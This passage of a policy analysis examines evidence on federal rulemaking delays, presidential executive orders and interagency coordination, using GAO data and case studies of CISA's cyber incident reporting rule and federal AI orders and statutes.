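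Figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, give a rough measure of whether agencies issue fewer rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) reports about 30,600 final rules from 2003 through 2010, or some 3,800 a year. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports just over 27,000 between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 2,300 a year. Major rules, however, rose from about 71 a year to 98. These are mostly rules with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, and they carry the heaviest procedural duties, so on McGarity's account they should have been affected most. Part of the rise is probably due to inflation, which pushes more rules over the fixed $100 million threshold, and to a burst of pandemic relief rules. Still, these figures do not suggest that agencies can no longer finish major rules.

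### Workplace safety

The best evidence for ossification comes from one agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. A quarter took over a decade, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). OSHA also issued fewer safety rules over time, falling from 47 in the 1980s and 1990s (more than two a year) to 11 from then until 2012 (about one a year).

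The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed delays on added procedure, strict court review and shifting priorities. When OSHA's leaders prioritized one standard, they took attention away from several others, and cutting procedural steps would not have restored it.

The experts and officials interviewed also disagreed about the courts. Several experts thought OSHA had lost so many cases that it now tried to make every standard lawsuit-proof. Agency officials denied this, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, and said there was no point in trying because they expected to be sued whatever they did. The GAO official who presented the report said that in some cases her team couldn't tell why a standard had taken so long. The slowest, a rule on scaffolds, took 19 years, and nobody had documented why, she told the magazine Safety+Health in *A delayed process*. Michael Silverstein, a former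 OSHA official, added that the agency had once tried to set firm priorities, but partisan fighting in the mid-1990s wrecked the attempt.

So even auditors with access to the agency could measure the delay much better than they could explain it.

### Skipping the public's turn

McGarity also predicted that agencies would bypass the process. One way is the good-cause exemption, which lets an agency issue a rule before taking comments. GAO's 2012 report examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 52 agencies, issued from 2003 through 2010. Agencies had published no prior proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of the rest.

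GAO's 2026 report found that agencies issued 1,177 major rules between 2013 and 2025, 128 of them (about 11 percent) without a prior proposal. The report counted only rules that agencies had labelled "interim final" or "direct final", so the figure is not comparable with the earlier 35 percent. An interim final rule takes effect at once and the agency takes comments afterwards. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects. The newer count left out other rules without a proposal, such as changes to the government's purchasing regulations.

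The trend within the newer study is more informative. Outside the pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten such major rules a year, and the number varied little over the twelve years. If the normal process had been gradually breaking down, agencies should have used the exemption more and more often. The number jumped in 2020 and 2021, when agencies used fast procedures for 55 rules responding to COVID-19.

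Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules. For 53 they cited another statute, sometimes alongside good cause, and often Congress had told them to skip the wait. The Small Business Administration issued 30 rules that way to run the pandemic loans that kept small firms' staff on the payroll. Congress removed the procedure in such cases because it wanted speed, so it is hard to count them as evasion.

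The ordinary timetable can still push an agency towards the exemption. In December 2020 Congress banned many surprise medical bills for insurance plans beginning in or after January 2022. Four agencies used the exemption to issue an interim final rule in July 2021. They accepted that the full process might have produced a rule by January, but said that insurers and hospitals would then have had no time to prepare.

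GAO didn't judge whether agencies' claims of good cause were justified, but found that they asked for comments afterwards on 99 percent of the interim final rules, up from 63 percent of comparable rules in the 2012 report. The public can therefore usually comment, but only once the rule is in force. The count ends on the day President Trump returned to office, before his administration began encouraging wider use of the exemption. It also excludes cases where an agency avoids rulemaking altogether, for example by issuing informal guidance or suing companies one at a time, which was McGarity's larger worry.

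### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement is about which rules to include in the sample. Only about 4 percent of the rules in GAO's 2026 count were major, and many of the others dealt with routine administration. If 96 of every 100 rules took six months and the four major ones took six years, the average would be less than nine months. If the major rules slowed to twelve years each, the average would still be under a year and the median would still be six months. A study of all rules could therefore make the system look healthy even if the most important rules were taking twice as long. A study of OSHA has the opposite problem, because researchers choose OSHA for its slowness.

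When a study starts timing a rule matters nearly as much. OSHA had been studying the dangers of silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer, since 1974, but by 2012 it hadn't published a proposal. A study that starts timing at the proposal would count none of those 38 years. GAO's seven-year average covers the time OSHA spent developing standards as well as finishing them, which is one reason its figures are so much longer than the Yackees'.

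Databases of published rules omit the rules that agencies never attempted. If procedure deters an agency from a subject, the rules it does publish may be the easy ones, which move quickly, so severe ossification could look like efficiency. Peterson and Napolio, in *Regulatory Productivity in Federal Administration*, partly avoid this problem by gathering data on all the rulemaking that followed from significant federal statutes, which can reveal laws that produced few rules or late ones. Their method still misses problems on which Congress never legislated, as is usually the case with a new technology. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, instead questioned 1,460 leaders of state agencies. Officials can describe rules they dropped, though they may also blame procedure for delays they caused themselves.

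None of these designs can easily show that procedure causes delay. The main federal procedures apply to most agencies at once, so there is no group of similar agencies without them to compare. Where procedures do differ, the rules with more steps usually have more at stake and would probably be slow anyway. The studies also don't measure staff or money. An agency with ten rule-writers and one with a hundred might follow identical procedures and finish years apart, and the statistics would show only that some agencies are slower. Finally, measuring how long a rule took does not show whether the extra months made it better.

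### The cyber incident reporting rule

The dates of a single rule can show what held it up, though they can't fill these gaps. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on March 15, 2022, after a run of attacks that included the 2021 hack of the Colonial Pipeline. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The requirement takes effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues a rule that defines which companies and incidents are covered.

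To speed up the rule, Congress gave CISA 24 months to publish a draft and another 18 months to issue the final version, according to the U.S. Code. It also exempted the rule from the main clearance requirements of the Paperwork Reduction Act.

According to CISA's own account in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026), the agency asked for ideas on its incident reporting rule in September 2022, received about 130 comments and held listening sessions that about 730 people attended. The draft was due on March 15, 2024, but other agencies were still reviewing it that day, as Inside Cybersecurity reported in *Lawmakers urge CISA to issue proposed rule for incident reporting* (2024). CISA published it on April 4, twenty days late, and received about 300 comments over the next 90 days. Many companies objected that the draft covered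 too many firms and too many minor incidents, and that it duplicated reports they already owed to other agencies.

About a month before the final rule was now due, in early October 2025, the White House's regulatory office moved the date to May 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025) gives three explanations. CISA said it wanted time to reduce the burden on industry and align the rule with other agencies' requirements. Lauren Boas Hayes, who had run the programme at CISA, thought the deadline was always going to be hard to meet without a Senate-confirmed director to make policy decisions. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration had "burned seven months doing nothing". Staff cuts at CISA had already made people doubt that it would finish on time.

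On February 13, 2026, CISA announced seven town hall meetings for March and April. The department's funding lapsed the next day because Congress hadn't passed its appropriation, and didn't resume until April 30. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reproduces the agency's warning that the lapse would probably delay the final rule. CISA moved the meetings to June 15–18, according to its Federal Register notice (2026), so it also missed the May target.

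Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that many speakers at the meetings wanted CISA to stop covering firms merely because of their size. Officials kept asking them for precise wording. Companies also asked which existing reports would excuse them from filing a second one with CISA. The law allows this if CISA and the other agency have agreed to share the information, but the draft didn't name any reports that would qualify.

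In July the government set a new target of September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1 and that it was still there on November 10. The usual 90-day limit on the review runs out on December 30. No news of the rule's release had appeared by early December, 14 months after the legal deadline. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else reports voluntarily.

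| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 – April 2024 | 25 | Consultation, drafting, review of the draft by other agencies |
| April – July 2024 | 3 | Public comment |
| July 2024 – January 2025 | 7 | No public step before the change of president |
| January 2025 – February 2026 | 13 | New administration postpones the rule to reduce its burden |
| February – June 2026 | 4 | Funding lapse, then the delayed town halls |
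| June – October 2026 | 3 | CISA finishes the rule |
| From October 2026 | 2 by early December | White House review |

Compulsory waiting accounts for at most nine of the 57 months: three for the comment period and six for two White House reviews at their usual limit. Procedure took longer than that, since CISA also had to study the rule's costs and answer 300 comments, but no public record separates the time spent on this work from the time spent deciding what the rule should require. Congress had left CISA the hardest questions, and those would have taken time under any procedure.

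The delay in the 13 months after the change of president looks mostly like a choice. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said in May 2025 that she would support reopening consultation with industry, but CISA did not announce the first meeting until nine months later, and no procedure required it to wait. A shortage of staff and the lack of a confirmed director probably contributed. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026, while CISA was still finishing the rule, it was preparing to hire about 250 people. The Senate's slowness in confirming a director and the funding lapse both came from veto points, although neither had anything to do with cyber reporting. The lapse caused about eleven weeks of delay.

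The Coast Guard, which is in the same department as CISA, also wrote a cybersecurity rule that requires incident reports. That rule took effect on July 16, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, while CISA's was still a draft. The department was therefore able to finish a cybersecurity rule, although the Coast Guard had an easier job. It already regulated the ships and port facilities concerned and didn't have to decide which companies in 16 sectors to include.

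Congress's two remedies therefore did little. Missing the deadlines carried no penalty that anyone feared, and dropping the paperwork clearance saved time, but other things caused most of the rule's delay.

### The AI reporting rule

The Commerce Department's attempt to collect information on large AI models produced a draft rule much faster but failed. President Biden issued his order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) less than eleven months later, on September 11, 2024. CISA had taken more than twice as long to produce a draft. The bureau could move faster because it was amending regulations it already used to survey defence-related industries.

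The proposal would have required companies developing advanced AI models or holding very large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal's legal basis was chiefly Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

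President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no final rule has appeared. The immediate cause was the new president's choice. The statute remained in place, so his administration could have continued work on the rule.

Procedure still helped decide the outcome, because the bureau had only 131 days between the proposal and the inauguration. A 30-day comment period and a full 90-day White House review would have left 11 days to read the comments and write the final text. But the White House has cleared many final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). A determined administration might have finished in time, though the next one could have started work on repealing the rule immediately.

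After the election, the new administration could delay CISA's rule but couldn't lawfully drop it, because a statute ordered the agency to act. No statute required the AI rule, and work on it stopped. A study that timed only completed rules would leave out the AI rule and so miss the most serious kind of delay.

In March 2026 Commerce withdrew another planned AI rule, on exports of AI chips, without any action by Congress or the courts. A former official told Reuters (Freifeld 2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security.

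## Counts of presidential orders and statutes

The AI reporting rule began and ended with presidential orders, and Congress voted on neither. This fits the evasion hypothesis, which holds that veto points push presidents to act alone. Researchers have tested the hypothesis by counting orders to see whether presidents issue more when Congress is hard to work with.

Most of these studies compare divided government with unified government, because party control is easy to observe. The comparison is only a rough test of whether gridlock leads presidents to act alone. If Krehbiel is right, Congress is often gridlocked under one-party control too, so presidents might act alone because of gridlock without doing so more often under divided government.

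### Fewer orders when the other party controls Congress

Howell (2003), in *Power without Persuasion*, counted 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, about 130 a year. A quarter concerned the civil service, and some of the early ones exempted an individual from mandatory retirement. To exclude such minor orders, Howell treated an order as significant if the press covered it or if members of Congress or judges mentioned it. He found that after 1945 presidents issued fewer significant orders under divided government and more when the majority in Congress was weak.

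Some of his examples do fit the evasion hypothesis. In the summer of 1998 the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill. Within days President Clinton restricted smoking in executive branch buildings and told agencies to monitor teenage smoking. But an order couldn't raise the price of cigarettes, as the bill would have, so it was a weak substitute.

*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) gives the clearest support for a link between gridlock and unilateral action. It covers 425 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1995, more than half of them by presidents and their appointees without a new statute. Howell and Lewis treated Congress as weaker when members' views differed more widely within and between the two chambers. When Congress went from fairly united to fairly divided, an agency was 10 or 18 percent more likely to come from executive action, depending on the measure.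 In a separate test on yearly totals, a shift half as large was associated with 0.4 to 0.8 more such agencies a year. Howell and Lewis warn that these yearly results, which cover only 50 years, are sensitive to how they set up the test.

Divided government didn't have the same effect in Howell and Lewis's two tests. In one, presidents were less likely to create agencies alone when the other party held Congress, and in the other it made no clear difference. Howell and Lewis think this is because Congress can close a new agency by not funding it. A president can reduce that risk by moving quickly. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Republicans had mocked the idea in Congress. By the time Congress took up a bill to authorize it, the Corps had 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have been hard.

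Agencies created by executive order lasted 8.8 years on average, compared with 17.6 for those created by statute. These figures are approximate because some agencies still existed when the data ended. Presidents would generally prefer a statute for this reason, according to Howell and Lewis.

### The majority party

*The Elusive Search for Presidential Power* (Chiou and Rothenberg 2014) examines what limits presidents, using data on executive orders from 1947 to 2003. Chiou and Rothenberg combined 19 sources, including newspapers, law reviews and histories, into a single score of each order's importance. They then built several models of what limits a president and compared their predictions with the number of significant orders over time. The best-fitting model was one in which the president needs the consent of the majority party in Congress.

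In the earlier example about dangerous biological material, the president stood at 20, the law's effect had drifted to 58, and he could move it to 34 because Congress couldn't override him. In Chiou and Rothenberg's account, he also has to satisfy the typical member of the majority party. If that member stands at 70, any tightening leaves the majority worse off, so he issues no order. If his own party has the majority and its typical member stands at 48, the party won't accept anything below 38, which is as far from 48 as 58 is.

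A president's own party can restrain him only when it controls Congress. Under divided government, his opponents restrain him. In both cases, the majority can punish him by attaching conditions to spending bills or holding up his appointments. Chiou and Rothenberg conclude that orders do little to help a president get around a gridlocked Congress. Their evidence is indirect, because the number of orders doesn't show how far each one moved policy or whom it pleased.

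### Staff in Congress

*Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) counts all non-ceremonial executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Presidents issued 55 percent more orders under divided government than under unified government before 1945, and 10 percent fewer afterwards.

Their explanation is that Congress used to have too few staff to restrain presidents. In 1914 its committees employed just over 300 people, and today they employ more than 3,000. Without staff to research a subject and draft detailed laws, members had to write vague ones that left presidents free to fill the gaps. In the 1940s Congress gave its committees professional staff and strengthened the research service that later became the Congressional Research Service. Presidents issued fewer orders under divided government as Congress spent more on itself, according to LSE's *How spending more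 money on Congress helps check the President's executive power*.

If this is right, a lack of capacity in Congress has mattered at least as much as veto points. But the early result rests on little evidence, because the party opposing the president held a chamber of Congress in only about six of the 40 years before 1945. Those were the last two years in office of Taft, Wilson and Hoover. The study controls for each president's final year, but it can't easily separate the effect of an opposed Congress from that of a presidency nearing its end. The later result is small, and it loses statistical significance if the data are split at 1946 or 1947 instead.

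### Memoranda

A presidential memorandum can have the same legal effect as an executive order, and the law doesn't require presidents to publish it. President Obama's protection from deportation for people who had arrived as children took the form of a memorandum from the Department of Homeland Security, so a count of his executive orders would miss it.

Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, gathered 33,921 presidential directives of every kind from 1946 to 2020. Nobody had rated most of them for importance, so they trained software on Chiou and Rothenberg's scores to predict a directive's importance from its wording. They treated the top 18 percent as significant, or about 80 a year.

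Kaufman and Rogowski counted every form of directive and found that presidents issued about 25 percent more significant directives under divided government. The effect was positive in all 64 versions of their test and statistically significant in 62. Under divided government, a significant directive was also 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be an executive order or a proclamation, the two forms that presidents must publish. The earlier studies had apparently mistaken this shift to other forms for a decline in the use of directives.

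This is the best recent evidence for the evasion hypothesis, but it has limits. The software learned to rate significance from executive orders and then rated memoranda, which may use different language. Counts also can't include orders that a president wanted but didn't dare to issue. The political scientist Dino Christenson argues in the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* that significant orders are scarce because presidents worry about how the public will react.

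Governors' orders provide a better test in one respect, because fifty state legislatures differ in ways that one Congress can't. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, analyzed 24,232 governors' orders from 1993 to 2013. Governors who faced an opposing legislature issued more orders if the legislature was polarized or its majority thin, and fewer if it could retaliate. So disagreement gives an executive a reason to act alone, but whether he does depends on how the legislature can respond. The U.S. Congress is polarized and almost never has a veto-proof majority, so it looks like the legislatures that governors could bypass without retaliation.

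### The record of 2025

President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, according to *Regulatory dark matter* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Presidents had averaged 46 a year over the previous five decades. By mid-December, Trump had passed the total for his first term, as Hennen (2025) reports in *Trump has already issued more executive orders in his second term*.

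In the first 100 days of his second term, Trump signed 143 executive orders and only five new laws, a record low, according to *Swept Away* (Rudalevige 2026). Divided government can't be the reason, because his party controlled both chambers. He issued 55 orders in all of 2017, when his party also controlled both chambers and the filibuster was just as strong, so something other than the obstacles in Congress must explain most of the increase.

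Trump's count is high partly because, as Rudalevige notes, his White House turned memoranda, and even the equivalent of press releases, into executive orders. One was about weak water pressure in American showers. By the middle of 2025, almost a quarter of the average order was introductory text with no legal effect. When critics accused Obama of overreach, he issued fewer orders and used other instruments instead. The count therefore exaggerates how much Trump did compared with other presidents, though Rudalevige thinks the orders still had large effects.

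Another explanation is that Congress let Trump issue so many orders. Members of a president's party gain little by opposing him, and Foster's argument that members may give up authority to avoid hard votes would apply here. Rudalevige also blames earlier Congresses for never tightening the emergency laws that Trump relied on. But Congress was about as compliant in 2017, so its compliance explains only why he could issue so many orders, not why he did.

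The president's own theory of his power fits the change better. The strong version of the unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives the president personal control of the whole executive branch, and that Congress can't shield any official from him. Trump fired regulatory commissioners whom statutes protected, and told the Justice Department to stop enforcing a law against bribing foreign officials. His budget director said the 1974 law limiting a president's power to withhold money was unconstitutional, and by June 2025 the GAO had almost 40 investigations open into alleged withholding. Congress had already passed these laws and the president was refusing to carry them out, so he wasn't getting around a stalled bill.

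Presidents may also act because the public is paying attention. *Public Opinion and Presidents' Unilateral Policy Agendas*, which covers 1954 to 2018, reports that presidents issue more orders on an issue as voters come to care about it. If voters came to care about a new technology, presidents would then issue a burst of orders on it whether or not Congress was blocked.

### AI orders and statutes since 2019

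The table lists the main federal orders and statutes on AI from 2019 to 2025. It leaves out memoranda, such as President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, and the military provisions on AI in the yearly defence acts.

| Date | Order or statute | Whom it bound, and to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 11, 2019 | Order 13859 | Agencies that fund research, to give AI priority |
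| Dec 3, 2020 | Order 13960 | Civilian agencies, to list their uses of AI and follow common principles |
| Dec 27, 2020 | AI in Government Act | The White House budget office, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI |
| Jan 1, 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | Agencies, to coordinate research; the federal standards institute, to write a voluntary risk framework |
| Oct 17, 2022 | AI Training Act | The budget office, to train officials who buy AI |
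| Dec 23, 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Agencies, to keep inventories of their AI uses |
| Aug 9, 2023 | Order 14105 | The Treasury, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology |
| Oct 30, 2023 | Order 14110 | Agencies, to do a long list of tasks; developers of the largest models, to report to the government |
| Jan 14, 2025 | Order 14141 | Two departments, to lease federal land for AI data centres, on clean-energy and labour conditions |
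| Jan 23, 2025 | Order 14179 | Agencies, to review and undo what they had done under Order 14110 |
| Apr 23, 2025 | Order 14277 | Agencies, to promote AI education |
| May 19, 2025 | Take It Down Act | Online platforms, to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a request |
| Jul 23, 2025 | Orders 14318, 14319 and 14320 | Agencies, to speed up data-centre permits, buy only language models they judge ideologically neutral, and promote AI exports |
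| Nov 24, 2025 | Order 14363 | The Energy Department, to build an AI platform for science |
| Dec 11, 2025 | Order 14365 | The Justice Department, to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Dec 18, 2025 | Defence authorization act for 2026 | The Treasury, to run investment controls like those of Order 14105 under a new statute |

Orders outnumber statutes twelve to six, but both mostly direct federal agencies, and very few bind anyone outside the government. Order 14110 did so under the Defense Production Act, and Order 14105 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents who act alone on AI therefore still depend on statutes that earlier Congresses passed.

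The timing of the orders gives the evasion hypothesis mixed support. Biden's 2023 orders came under divided government, and Congress hadn't passed a general AI law. But Order 14110 also came 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, when public interest in AI had jumped, and eight of the twelve orders date from 2025, seven of them under unified government. Order 14365 most resembles a president getting around a blocked Congress, since the administration had wanted Congress to override state AI laws. But senators had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop such a measure from a budget bill, so a small minority didn't block it.

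Some orders prepared the way for statutes. Trump's 2020 order required agencies to list their uses of AI, and two years later Congress wrote that duty into law. The investment controls also began with an order and later became law. Rudalevige describes research by Bolton and Thrower that found, more generally, that orders complement new laws more often than they substitute for them.

Congress also got around its own veto points by passing four of the six statutes as parts of much larger spending or defence bills, which members are reluctant to block. Trump vetoed the defence bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

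Trump revoked two of the orders, Order 14110 after 448 days and Order 14141 after 190. The other ten were still in force at the end of 2025. Biden had kept both of Trump's first-term orders, and Trump kept Biden's investment order, so the orders that survived a change of president were those both parties could accept. In 2026 Trump added Order 14409, which provides for early government access to the most capable models.

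### What the courts have allowed

When Howell wrote in 2003, courts rarely stopped presidents who acted alone. They had overturned none of Franklin Roosevelt's wartime seizures of factories and coal companies. They have been less deferential lately. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down Biden's cancellation of student debt, which rested on a law about national emergencies. Its ruling of February 2026 against President Trump's emergency tariffs went further, because the tariffs were central to his economic policy. According to the American Society of International Law, the tariffs included a baseline 10 percent on imports from all trading partners and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods.

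The Court had to decide whether the emergency powers act's grant of authority to "regulate" imports includes the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, distinguished regulating imports from taxing them, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* calls this distinction the core of the decision.

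That reasoning leaves most technology measures under the act standing. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains that presidents may still use the act to block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign-related transactions. The ruling poses little threat to Order 14105, which restricts investments rather than taxing them, and Congress has since given such controls their own statute. A president would need a different law to impose a duty on foreign AI chips.

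The emergency powers act also protects personal communications and the exchange of information, which limits its use against software. Federal judges cited these protections when they blocked Trump's 2020 attempt to use the act to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and they might also make it hard to ban a foreign chatbot. Congress passed its own TikTok law in 2024, requiring a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law, although it plainly required action.

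The Defense Production Act raises a similar question of wording. It lets the government collect information from industry, so a duty to report on AI models, like the one in Order 14110, has a reasonable basis in the text. A rule requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would be much harder to defend, especially before the three justices in the tariff majority who relied on the major questions doctrine.

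The Supreme Court has also made it harder to stop an order quickly. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) it held that federal judges probably can't block a president's policy nationwide, only for the people who sued. Groups can still bring class actions, and some have. But a company or state that objects to an order on a new technology may now win its own case while the order still applies to everyone else.

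## Audits of how agencies carry out shared tasks

Once a president has signed an order and no court has blocked it, agencies still have to carry it out. Many of the AI orders since 2019 gave work to several agencies, so they are a test of the claim that agencies work together badly on shared problems. Auditors and university researchers have checked how much of the work got done. Much of it needed no rulemaking or outside consent, so veto points are unlikely to explain any failure to do it.

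### What auditors look for

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) sets out eight practices that GAO expects of agencies with a shared problem. Its auditors check whether the agencies have agreed on the outcome they want and can track progress towards it, and whether they have a lead agency or official and a way to sustain leadership over the years. They check who is doing what, how the group makes decisions, and whether everyone with the necessary knowledge is taking part. They ask where the staff and money will come from, including whether the law lets agencies pool funds. They also check whether the agencies trust one another, share data, define terms the same way and have put their agreements in writing.

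For the DNA printers, auditors might ask whether Commerce, the health department and the FBI had agreed which of them was in charge, and whether they meant to prevent dangerous orders or only to investigate them afterwards. GAO found a gap of this kind in work on radioactive materials. Several agencies were supporting research into safer substitutes for the materials that hospitals and factories use, partly to keep those materials out of weapons. But the government had no overall strategy and hadn't set clear goals for the substitutes.

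GAO updated the list from a 2012 version by reading recent research and interviewing nine specialists and six senior officials who had led shared projects. It then searched 58 of its own earlier reports for examples. It didn't compare the results of groups that followed the practices with those of groups that didn't. The list is therefore advice based on experience, and an agency that falls short of it has a weak arrangement but may still get good results. The list also treats poor coordination mainly as a management problem. Only the question about how the group makes decisions comes close to addressing whether one agency can block another.

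### The High-Risk List

Every two years GAO publishes a list of the parts of government most exposed to waste, mismanagement or failure. The latest edition, *High-Risk Series* (2025), lists 38 areas. GAO rates each area on five criteria: committed leaders, enough staff and money, a plan, monitoring, and demonstrated progress. Twenty areas are on the list partly because agencies have too few staff or the wrong skills. Gene Dodaro, who then ran GAO, told a House committee in 2025 that the federal workforce "doesn't have the proper skills" for many important areas, according to Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025).

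GAO also marks the areas that need coordinated work by several organizations, so shared tasks can be compared with tasks that mostly belong to one agency. Two of the 38 areas have no ratings. The other 36 divide as follows.

| Kind of area | Areas | Criteria met | Criteria partly met | Criteria not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several organizations | 17 | 12 | 62 | 11 |
| Mostly one agency's job | 19 | 31 | 63 | 1 |

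The shared areas met 14 percent of their criteria and the others met 33 percent. Almost all the outright failures were in shared areas.

Congress could account for part of the gap, because GAO thinks ten of the 17 shared areas probably need a new statute, compared with six of the other 19. But the gap remains without those areas. The seven remaining shared areas met 4 of their 35 criteria, and the 13 others met 19 of 65. This supports the coordination claim, though the numbers are small and every area is on the list because something had gone wrong. Shared problems may also be inherently harder. Some, such as Medicaid, depend on the states as much as on other federal agencies.

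Federal food safety work is both divided among agencies and short of inspectors. Fifteen agencies administer at least 30 food safety laws, and a working group that the government set up in 2009 to coordinate some of them hasn't met since 2011. The Food and Drug Administration inspected an average of only 917 foreign food facilities a year from 2018 to 2023, against a target of 19,200. Merging the agencies would not by itself add inspectors.

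Three entries deal with technology. Cybersecurity has been on the list since 1997, the protection of technologies critical to national security since 2007, and the buying and management of computer systems since 2015. The first two each met one criterion and partly met four, with no change since 2023. The third met none, and was one of only three areas whose rating fell. Some of its worst cases are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is on its fourth attempt since 2001 to replace its health records system. By December 2024, the department had installed the new system at six sites, with more than 160 to go.

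Agencies have done most of what GAO asked on cybersecurity. GAO's *Government Performance* (2025), a December statement to Congress, counts 4,441 recommendations since 2010. Agencies had carried out, or GAO had otherwise closed, 87 percent of them, and the number still open had fallen from 764 to 593 in ten months. Yet GAO thinks the government is still moving too slowly for the threat. Attackers change their methods, so agencies can fix most of the faults that auditors found in past years and still be exposed. GAO took the Year 2000 computer problem off its High-Risk List after four years, but that work had a fixed end date.

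### Overlapping programmes

Since 2011 GAO has also reported every year on programmes in which several agencies do similar work or each handle part of the same job. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) covers 2,148 suggestions from those years. By March 2026 Congress and the agencies had fully carried out 72 percent and partly carried out another 6 percent. The share fully carried out was 71 percent a year earlier, according to Government Executive (2025). The 72 percent figure leaves out 165 suggestions that GAO dropped because circumstances had changed. Counting those as not done would lower it to 66 percent.

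Agencies had fully carried out 74 percent of GAO's recommendations to them, and Congress 43 percent of those to it. Members of the last two Congresses had introduced bills on 30 of the 82 suggestions to Congress that remained open, but none of the bills had fully settled the matter by February 2026. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) records that Congress acted in July 2025 on GAO's 2008 suggestion for closer financial control of state experiments with Medicaid.

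The theory of veto points would predict that difference. But GAO turns to Congress when an agency lacks the power to act, and those cases are often the most contested. Under one open suggestion, Medicare would pay hospital outpatient departments the same rates as doctors' offices, saving an estimated $157 billion over ten years, much of it at hospitals' expense.

These rates are a poor measure of coordination because many of the suggestions only aim to save money. Only 17 of the 38 new topics in the 2026 edition concern duplicated or divided work. In one of those 17, GAO found that 13 agencies were fighting consumer scams without a national strategy or any joint effort to measure how common scams are.

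GAO doesn't think sharing a task is always a mistake, and its examples also include poor coordination within a single department. The Department of Health and Human Services runs one programme that prepares local health departments for emergencies and another that prepares hospitals. It had formal arrangements linking the two before 2020 but none by 2026. By contrast, two Defense Department agencies that were both planning missile-tracking satellites agreed in writing in 2022 that one would take the satellites and the other the requirements. GAO puts the saving at about $3.8 billion over seven years.

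The total overlap among federal programmes is unknown. Since 2011 the law has required the White House budget office to keep a complete inventory of these programmes, but in March 2026 GAO found that the inventory still fell short on 13 of 20 legal requirements and left out defence and foreign aid programmes.

### The AI orders of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether agencies had carried out two of President Trump's first-term executive orders, 13859 and 13960, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They read the three texts line by line and listed 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

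About 27 percent of the requirements could be confirmed as met. Agencies had missed the deadline on another 16 percent, and the public record was inconclusive on the remaining 58 percent. Many of the finished tasks were late. The White House budget office, for example, issued its guidance on how agencies should regulate AI about 16 months after the deadline.

That guidance told regulators to publish plans by May 2021 listing their legal powers over AI and any rules they were considering. Eighteen months after the deadline, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from five of the 41 agencies they thought the guidance covered. The health department's plan listed four planned regulatory actions and 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI. The five also included the Energy Department's plan, which had "None" in every section.

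Order 13960 also required agencies to publish a yearly list of their own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies that the order may have covered, 168 had published nothing. Small agencies may have had nothing to list, but the 168 included 78 of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees and nearly half of the agencies known to use machine learning. The housing department listed no uses, although an earlier study had found some.

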